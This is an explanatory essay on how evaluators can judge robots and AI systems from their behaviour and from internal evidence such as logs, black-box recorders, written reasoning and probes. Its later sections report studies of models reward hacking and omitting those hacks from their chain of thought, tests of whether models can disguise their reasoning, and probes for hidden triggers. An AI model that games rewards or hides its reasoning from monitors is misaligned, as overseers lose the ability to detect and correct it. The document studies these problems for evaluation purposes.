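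Operators also make it harder to assign responsibility. Just Tech reports that Waymo's chief safety officer told the US Senate in 2026 that the company relies on remote staff in the Philippines to help in situations the cars can't resolve. Weeks earlier, a Waymo car had struck a child near a school. Just Tech does not report that a remote worker was involved in that collision, but investigators can't assign responsibility for such an accident until they know whether one was.

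### What a Turing test measures

In the original test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analysed 1,023 such games of up to five minutes each. The machines included GPT-4.5, now an old model, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

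| System | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a particular character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play the same character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

GPT-4.5 scored twice as high when instructed to play an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture and wrote short messages with some slang. The model itself hadn't changed, so the score can't measure its intelligence alone. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness, and of whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing.

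The judges' behaviour supports this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a real person. The researchers delayed the machines' messages by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing, because an instant reply would have revealed a machine, however good the reply was.

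When judges can't identify the machine, its outputs may be like a person's, or the judges may be missing the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separate these possibilities by measuring "encoding" (how much information about the source the text contains) and "readout" (how well a judge uses it). They collected answers to Strange Stories, a test in which people explain why characters in short stories lie, joke or misunderstand each other. They kept only correct answers and paired each model's answer with a person's. 3,824 people judged one pair each, picking out either the human's answer or the AI's.

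A simple statistical model that used 12 features, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, identified the source with 98.3% accuracy for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. People did much worse. Their sensitivity, on a scale where 0 is guessing and the highest possible score in this design was about 2.6, depended on the model and the task:

| Judge and texts | Asked to find the AI's answer | Asked to find the person's answer |
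|---|---|---|
| People judging GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People judging GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 judging GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-5's answers therefore still contained the information, but people mostly failed to use it. Many still relied on length, which had distinguished GPT-4's answers from a person's but no longer distinguished GPT-5's. An evaluator who wants to know whether a robot has a hidden operator should not rely on an audience's impressions. A statistical analysis of the robot's timing might reveal signs of an operator that the audience misses.

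Better judges would still be answering a limited question, because punctuation and typing errors can reveal who wrote an answer but not whether the writer understood the story. *Towards human-compatible autonomous car* (2022) describes a similar test for cars, in which passengers say whether a human or an AI was driving. A passenger who can't tell the difference has learned something about how smoothly the car drives, but very little about how it will react to a closed lane.

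### Searle's room and Block's table

Two well-known arguments in philosophy go further and conclude that even perfect behaviour wouldn't settle what is inside.

In his Chinese room argument (1980), John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols, follows the rules and passes out other symbols, which are excellent answers. The people outside think they are talking with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program does only what the man does, so running the right program can't be enough for understanding.

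One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, which would make him the whole system, and he would still understand no Chinese. Another reply is to put the program in a robot, with cameras and arms that connect its symbols to real things. Searle answered that the camera signals would reach the man as more symbols, and that he wouldn't know his own symbols were moving an arm. Many philosophers find these answers unconvincing, particularly the first, because something in the system might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't.

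Ned Block (1981) imagines a plainly unintelligent machine that would pass an hour-long Turing test. Its programmers have somehow written down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whatever the judge types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

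Nobody could build Block's lookup machine. If a judge could choose among 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, there would be 1,000^30 = 10^90 possible conversations, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. The size of the table still helps a tester, because a robot that copes with a long, unpredictable conversation can't be doing it by lookup. A staged demonstration with three questions agreed in advance doesn't rule out lookup, because the robot needs only three stored answers.

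### Behaviour as evidence

A tester who can't prove which process is inside a robot can still find out which is more likely. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed behaviour under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose a tester holds a banana to her ear and asks the robot who is calling, and the robot makes a fitting joke. If a robot with a language model would do this half the time and a scripted robot once in 1,000 times, the joke multiplies the odds in favour of a language model over a script by 500. But if a hidden operator would also make a fitting joke half the time, the joke doesn't change the odds between an operator and a language model.

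To tell a remote operator from a language model, the tester needs a test that would affect them differently. Most operators would struggle to quickly summarise a long document in an obscure language, but a company that wants to hide its operator can give that person a language model to consult. Disconnecting the robot from the internet would stop a remote operator, but it would also stop a model running on a distant server.

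This reply works well against Block, whose machine becomes less plausible with every unexpected question, but less well against Searle. If a system that understands and one that doesn't would behave identically in every test, the likelihood ratio is always 1 and no amount of testing changes the odds. Turing's answer was that we judge other people by their behaviour too, so we would have no grounds for calling a person intelligent but not a machine that behaves the same way. But we know that other people have brains like ours, and we don't know that about a robot. Jones and Bergen more modestly treat a Turing test, to the extent that it indicates intelligence at all, as one kind of evidence among several.

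### Claims that a robot understands or empathises

"This robot understands how you feel" can mean that it detects distress, that it responds helpfully, or that it feels something itself. An evaluator can test the first two from the robot's outputs. Testing the third this way is open to Searle's objection that a machine could produce the right outputs without having the mental state they suggest.

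People readily make the third kind of judgement on little evidence. Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind* reports on an experiment in which participants attributed a mind to iCub although researchers were controlling it. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* describes how a team produced such an impression. iCub watched documentary videos with participants and appeared to react with sadness, awe or happiness. An actor had recorded its voice, and an experimenter played the greetings. The team had programmed each reaction to occur at the climax of the video, so iCub would have reacted the same way if someone had swapped in a different video.

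Swapping the video is a simple perturbation test, which changes a task slightly to see whether the behaviour changes as it should. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) used such tests on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. Language models had to predict how a human observer would see a robot's behaviour, for instance whether the person would find it explicable. The situations came from five domains, and people could judge them correctly. The models did extremely well at first, but not after small changes to the tasks.

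Those models are several generations old. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 got all 120 of its Strange Stories answers right, while only 267 of 424 human answers earned full marks. An evaluator shouldn't assume that a current model would fail the way the older ones did. But a high score on a standard test doesn't show that the model would still do well if the test were changed slightly, so the evaluator should also try altered versions.

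For the handover robot, suppose a woman leaves her mug on the table and goes out, and someone moves it to a shelf. When she returns and reaches towards the table, the robot tells her where the mug is. It may be tracking what she believes, or it may announce the location of any object that has moved. The tester can vary the scene:

- **She watches the move through a glass door.** She already knows where the mug is, so the robot shouldn't need to tell her.
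- **Someone tells her about the move on the phone, within the robot's hearing.** Again, she knows.
- **The mug is a bowl.** Her belief is still wrong, so the robot should still tell her.

A robot that gets all three cases right, along with many other variations, probably keeps some record of what she knows. If it speaks up in every case, it is probably just reporting moved objects. Neither result is evidence about whether the robot cares that she finds her mug.

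The evaluator could also ask the robot to explain itself, but its explanation is just another output. Zhao and colleagues compared the reasons GPT-5 gave for its judgements with the features that predicted them. GPT-5 named many of the right features but was wrong about which way some of them affected its judgements. For example, it said it treated greater detail as a sign of AI writing, but more detail made it more likely to answer "human". People's explanations were closer to what they had done, though far from perfect.

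### Robots that conceal an ability

A robot can also mislead people about itself. The philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception, which Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, turned into short stories. Each of 498 people read one:

- **External state deception** misrepresents the world. A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon.
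- **Hidden state deception** conceals something the robot can do. A cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly records video of a guest.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests an ability or feeling that the robot lacks. A shop robot complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore.

| Story | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Approval (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about the husband | 62.4 | 22.7 |
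| Secret recording | 78.3 | −74.6 |
| Claim of soreness | 60.4 | −39.3 |

Most readers of the recording story also blamed someone besides the robot. Of 161 people, 111 named the owner or manager of the property and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. For the other two stories, more than three-quarters of readers said nobody besides the robot had deceived anyone.

The study used only one story for each kind of deception, so it can't show that people object to hidden abilities in general. Secretly filming a guest invades their privacy whether the camera is in a robot or a smoke alarm, and a robot that hid its ability to play chess would probably upset fewer people.

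The three kinds also overlap. *RoboLeaks* (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues) describes researcher Henrik Sætra's objection that people often infer a robot's hidden states from its surface behaviour. If a robot turns its head away, a guest may think it isn't watching, even though a second camera is still recording.

Secret recording is especially hard to detect from outputs because a robot that records can clean a room the same way as one that doesn't. A tester can detect the recording only if it affects something visible. She could mention an invented name near the robot while it appears to be off, then ask it about that name a week later. If the robot recognises the name, it was listening, but a failure to recognise it doesn't rule out recording, because the robot may have sent the recording to its owner without using it.

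Short tests are also likely to miss deception that does show in behaviour. Esposito and colleagues cite studies of games in which people couldn't at first tell a deceptive robot from an honest one but grew more suspicious as they played. Obviously misleading movements stopped fooling people who had got used to them, while subtle or changing movements kept people uncertain.

Esposito and colleagues propose giving robots signs of lying that seem involuntary, like those people show when they are nervous, so that users have a chance to notice the lie. They haven't tested this yet. The signs might make a well-meant lie easier to detect, but a company that wanted to hide a camera would have no reason to add them, so an evaluator couldn't treat their absence as evidence of honesty.

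## Adding evidence from inside the robot

Evidence from inside a robot can answer some of the questions that its behaviour leaves open. For example, if a cleaning robot were secretly recording its owner, a wiring diagram would show the microphone and a network log would show the uploads. The amount of evidence an evaluator gets depends on the maker, who may share only a few design documents or let the evaluator measure a neural network's activity while it runs.

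### Design documents

Many conclusions drawn from outputs rest on assumptions that outputs can't establish. Design documents can support some of these assumptions. For example, they can state whether the robot's model picks actions at random, whether the robot remembers earlier users, what a restart clears and whether a remote operator can take over.

Documents are especially useful for showing that a robot lacks something, which no number of trials can do. If the wiring diagram includes no microphone, the evaluator can open one robot to check the diagram and then mostly stop worrying that the robots secretly record speech.

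However, documents describe the robot its engineers meant to build. For a learned system, even an accurate description of the design may omit the rule the system follows. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that the patterns a learned component uses depend on its training data as well as its code and objectives. In its example, a vision component might stop a vehicle whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape. The design document would still describe the component as recognising stop signs.

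Training records can help the evaluator choose test conditions. If they show that every demonstration of a handover took place in bright light, the evaluator knows to test the robot in dim light.

### What a log adds to a failed handover

When BERT2 keeps its gripper shut in front of a person who is ready to take the object, an outsider can't tell why. Suppose the robot also keeps a log of its sensor readings, its decision, its command to the gripper and the gripper's position, each with a time. The same visible failure could then leave any of these records:

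| Log entry | Sensing fault | Late reading | Decision fault | Gripper fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Looking away | Looking at the object, but after the time limit | Looking at the object | Looking at the object |
| Pressure and location | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Decision | Keep hold | Time out | Keep hold | Release |
| Command to gripper | None | None | None | Open |
| Gripper position | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |

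If the fault is in sensing, the program responded correctly to wrong information, so rewriting it would waste time. A decision fault is a bug in the program, since the information it received was correct, and a gripper fault needs a mechanic.

The evaluator still needs the video. A properly working robot would also log "looking away" if the person was looking away, so the evaluator can identify a sensing fault only by comparing the log with an independent record of what the person did.

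A log can also reveal when a faulty gaze sensor and a bug cancel each other out, making a handover look normal. It would show that the robot released the object right after the sensor read "looking away".

This works well for BERT2 because its program makes an explicit decision. The box-carrying humanoid of Marra and colleagues turns images and estimated forces into hand movements without an intermediate step labelled "release". An engineer could still use a log to tell a wrong force estimate from a wrong response to a correct one, but the log wouldn't explain the response. The engineer could then rerun the model on the logged inputs (and the logged noise, if the model is random) with one input changed, such as the length of the pull.

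The Department of Defense guidebook goes further and recommends "cognitive instrumentation", tools built into a system to record how it perceives, reasons and plans. It says testers can use these tools to tell whether a problem comes from coding errors, inadequate algorithms, insufficient training data or hardware. Insufficient training data seems the hardest of these to diagnose from a recording, and the guidebook describes no experiment in which anyone did so. It also acknowledges that the tools can produce an overwhelming amount of data, that resources for the method are lacking, and that AI components may still be hard to understand.

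### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. The name is confusing here because the device supplies information from inside the robot, which black-box testing does not use.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supports giving robots an "ethical governor", a component that evaluates which actions are acceptable. It argues that recording the governor's internal states would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. This is plausible if the governor is made of explicit rules, but a complete recording of a large neural network might amount to billions of numbers that nobody can interpret.

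Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft open standard. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. The recorder stores three kinds of record:

- **One record about the robot**, including its name, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it.
- **One record about the stored data**, including the number of records and the dates of the oldest and newest.
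- **Many records of the robot's operation**, with fields for touch sensors, microphones, camera images, the position each motor was told to reach, the position it did reach, and each decision with the reason for it.

These fields cover most of the log for the stuck gripper. None records gaze, but a manufacturer can define extra fields. But every field about sensors, movements and decisions is optional. An operational record needs little more than the time and a checksum (a short code calculated from the record to detect accidental damage). A manufacturer could therefore follow the draft and still have nothing useful to give an investigator.

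Storage is also limited, so a full recorder overwrites its oldest records. The draft's example is a recorder with 400 records covering two months, or about seven a day. A robot that wrote a record every tenth of a second during a three-second handover would use 30 records per handover, so a recorder of that size would hold only the last 13 handovers. If someone reported a scald the next day, the records of that handover might already have been overwritten.

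The recorder also depends on the robot's controller for accurate data. If the controller reports that someone had a grip when nobody did, the recorder will store the false report, and the checksum won't detect the error. The checksum doesn't prevent tampering either. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic one, so anyone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum to match.

Winfield and colleagues would also like robots to use the recorder to answer questions from their users, such as "Why did you just do that?" As they acknowledge, the robot would have to read from its own recorder, which breaks the one-way rule.

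### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. During a handover, a model might write that the man has only two fingers on the handle, so the robot should wait. After a single trial, an evaluator who could read this would have a possible reason for the robot's pause, while one who saw only the robot's behavior might need dozens of trials with different grips.

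The best evidence for reading such text comes from programming tasks. *CoT Monitoring* describes how GPT-4o could read the reasoning of a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to look for reward hacking (scoring well through a shortcut the designers didn't intend). Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Both models are now old, and neither was controlling a robot.

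A model's written reasoning is less useful as evidence if the model can disguise it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports on a set of more than 14,000 tasks that test this. In one, a model has to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1% across more than 13 models, with most below 10%. The same models followed such instructions in their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, noticed the mistake, and then used it four more times.

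This is reassuring, but not for every model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet. The test also measures whether a model can steer its reasoning on request, not whether the reasoning mentions everything that mattered.

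Training can make such omissions more common. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but the model didn't stop hacking. The share of hacks that its reasoning left out rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

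According to a passage Cheng quotes from Google's safety report, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the same run. If those signs track the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the percentages may not apply to other systems. Google uses the episode to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

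A robot's written reasoning is therefore stronger evidence when it mentions a problem than when it doesn't. If the model writes that it will let go early to save time, the evaluator should take this seriously, but the model may also do so without ever writing it. Before relying on the text, an evaluator should ask whether the maker trained the model on what it writes in its reasoning.

The log provides a partial check on the model's reasoning. If the model writes that a woman has a firm grip on the cup while the touch sensor reads zero, its reasoning is flawed, even if she catches the cup. In a simulator, the evaluator could also change the sensor reading and see whether the reasoning and the action change together. Neither check is possible with a model that turns images directly into movements, because it writes no reasoning.

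### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small program that examines a network's internal activity and gives a yes-or-no answer about it. Srivastava analyses a probe that tries to detect whether a hidden trigger has activated, such as the dim light that makes a handover robot let go too early. Two numbers describe its accuracy:

- **Sensitivity**, α₁, is the probability that the probe says yes when the trigger is active.
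- **Specificity**, α₀, is the probability that it says no when the trigger is not active.

Srivastava combines the probe's sensitivity and specificity into a measure of its quality, γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. A perfect probe has a quality of 1, and one whose output is random has a quality of 0. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, γ is 0.8.

When the trigger is rare, most of such a probe's flags are false alarms. If the trigger is active in one laboratory handover in 1,000, the probe will flag about 101 of every 1,000 handovers, and about 100 of those will be false alarms. In homes where the trigger is active half the time, 90% of the probe's flags will be correct.

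An evaluator who knows the probe's accuracy can correct for these mistakes. If the trigger is active in a share p of handovers, the probe will flag a share

q = pγ + (1 − α₀).

Solving for p gives p = (q − (1 − α₀)) / γ. If the probe flags 42% of handovers, the trigger is active in about (0.42 − 0.10)/0.8 = 40% of them.

To estimate the average harm in ordinary use, the evaluator also needs to know how harmful the robot is with and without the trigger. Srivastava gives a number of samples that is enough to keep the error in the final estimate within ε, except with probability η:

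m ≥ (18 / (γ²ε²)) × ln(12/η).

Here ε is the error the evaluator will tolerate, not the trigger rate in tests. For γ = 0.8, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the calculation is 18/(0.64 × 0.01) × ln 240 ≈ 2,812 × 5.48 ≈ 15,400. The evaluator needs that many samples from ordinary use and the same number from tests. Halving the tolerated error would quadruple both numbers. Even with a perfect probe, the evaluator would need about 9,900 of each.

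### How much of the advantage comes from the probe

Srivastava presents probing as a way around the limits on output-only testing. But his probing evaluator also gets samples from ordinary use, which his output-only evaluators don't get. We should give an output-only evaluator the same samples to find out what the probe contributes.

Suppose this evaluator observes a random sample of handovers in people's homes, records the harm in each (0 if the person gets the cup safely, 1 if the robot drops it) and takes the average. Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava also uses, says that the average of m independent results between 0 and 1 is wrong by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). Setting this equal to η gives

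m = ln(2/η) / (2ε²).

For the same ε and η, that is ln(40)/0.02, or about 185 handovers. The evaluator doesn't need a probe, or even to have thought of a trigger, because a random sample of ordinary handovers will include dim rooms as often as they occur. The advantage in Srivastava's comparison therefore comes from seeing ordinary use, not from the probe alone.

The gap between 185 and 15,400 exaggerates how much data probing needs, because Srivastava's formula gives a number that is sufficient but larger than necessary. His proof also contains a mistake. Its formula for correcting the harm estimates for the probe's errors doesn't hold in general. Suppose the trigger is active in 10% of handovers and the robot drops the cup only then. If the probe's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the formula estimates the harm with the trigger as 0.56 instead of 1, even with more samples.

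The evaluator can fix the mistake by using the total harm in the flagged and unflagged handovers instead of the averages. But if the evaluator has observed the harm in ordinary use, the corrected parts add up to the plain average of all the handovers. The probe's accuracy cancels out because sorting handovers into two groups doesn't change how many cups fell.

A probe becomes useful when the evaluator can't see what happened. A family might let its robot send back a daily count of the probe's flags but no video or sound from the kitchen. For a probe with γ = 0.8, about 290 randomly chosen handovers would be enough to estimate how often the trigger is active, to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The evaluator could then dim the lights in the laboratory, measure how often the robot drops a cup, and combine the two figures. This assumes that the robot reacts to dim light the same way in the kitchen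 and the laboratory, and that the probe is equally accurate in both.

A probe could also speed up testing if the trigger only sometimes causes a drop. If the robot drops one cup in ten in dim light, an evaluator might need several dim trials to see a drop, while a good probe would probably flag the first trial.

In either case, somebody has to build the probe and measure its sensitivity, which requires examples in which the trigger is known to be active. Testers can collect such examples for dim light, but not for a trigger that nobody has thought of. Srivastava takes the probe's accuracy as given and doesn't measure it for a real system.

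Both kinds of evaluator also need a sample of ordinary use by the robot's real users. Sampling a stand-in group instead can add an error of up to τL, where L is the difference in harm with and without the trigger, and τ is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the stand-in group and the real users. For example, if real customers use the robot in dim light half the time but volunteers do so only 30% of the time, τ is at least 0.2. With L = 1, the extra error could be 0.2, twice the tolerated error in the calculations above.

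### Should an explanation count for more than a good record?

Evidence from inside a robot can help military testers predict how it will behave in situations they haven't tested. The Department of Defense guidebook lists unknown performance in such situations among the risks of black-box components. It estimates that an autonomous system could encounter billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, people and other conditions, so most of them will remain untested. An engineer who knows that a robot lets go after a pull of a certain strength and duration can predict what it will do with a new object much better than one who knows only that it passed 300 trials with cups.

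The opposing view is that measured performance should count for more than an explanation of how the robot works. The philosopher Alex John London has made this argument about medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. If an opaque robot drops one mug in 3,000 and a fully documented one drops one in 200, someone who drinks hot tea has good reason to choose the opaque one, because explaining a drop afterward doesn't prevent the burn.

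Access to a robot's code doesn't guarantee good predictions of its behavior. The testers of the robot BERT2 could read its whole program, but they discovered only through simulations that its hand moved too fast.

The disagreement is mostly about how closely future use will resemble the conditions in which the record was collected. If conditions stay similar, the record already includes the effects of mechanisms that nobody understands, so explaining them adds little to the estimate of risk. But the record may not apply to different conditions. Waymo's cars had an excellent record on city streets, but it couldn't show how they would deal with a closed freeway lane. A correct explanation of how the cars detect closures might have helped.

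A family whose home resembles the ones in the trials should go by the better record. If a hospital wants to use the same robot with patients who have tremors, an explanation of how the robot detects a grip gives it good reason to expect trouble or success, but it should still test the robot. The guidebook recommends instruments for looking inside a system, but also says that extensive testing is the only way to measure the uncertainty about whether a learned component had representative training data.

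The guidebook also recommends a safeguard that doesn't require anyone to understand the model. In runtime assurance, a simpler, deterministic program monitors the system and takes over if it leaves its safe limits. On a handover robot, such a program could keep the gripper shut whenever the force sensor detects no pull, whatever the model commands. Engineers still have to choose the limits, which the guidebook calls a significant challenge. In this example, the safeguard would fail if the force sensor were faulty.

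### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. An independent body that has to assess a system can examine its training and testing data. It can also request access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only if this is necessary and other reasonable checks have proved insufficient. The Act does not give this access to a consumer group that buys a robot in a shop.

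The rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. According to *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026), the EU moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) explains that the relevant technical standards would not have been ready by the original date.

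The amendments also changed how the Act applies to machinery. The European Parliament wanted to exempt a range of regulated products, including machinery, toys and medical devices, and Caroli reports that this dispute nearly derailed the negotiations. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, machinery products with AI components need to comply only with the safety rules for their own sector, which must protect health and safety equally well. A handover robot probably counts as machinery, so an assessor may not be able to rely on the AI Act for access to its model.

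The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, requires some logging. Control systems whose behaviour evolves through machine learning must record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, so that national authorities can ask for it. This is closer to an ethical black box than anything in the AI Act's rules on assessment. It's less clear whether the requirement applies to a robot whose model stops learning before it goes on sale.

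Two technical standards also deal with evidence from inside a robot. IEEE 7001, published in 2022, sets out levels of transparency for several groups, including users, certifiers and accident investigators. A robot that explains its actions clearly but keeps no records can therefore score well for users and badly for investigators. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the personal care standard behind some of BERT2's requirements, accepts several ways of checking that a robot is safe, including practical tests, measurements, and examination of circuit diagrams and software. A complete assessment can therefore require more than outputs.

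The Department of Defense guidebook describes itself as "not a directive" and excludes commercial systems that aren't intended for military use. The maker of a household robot can use its methods but has no obligation to.
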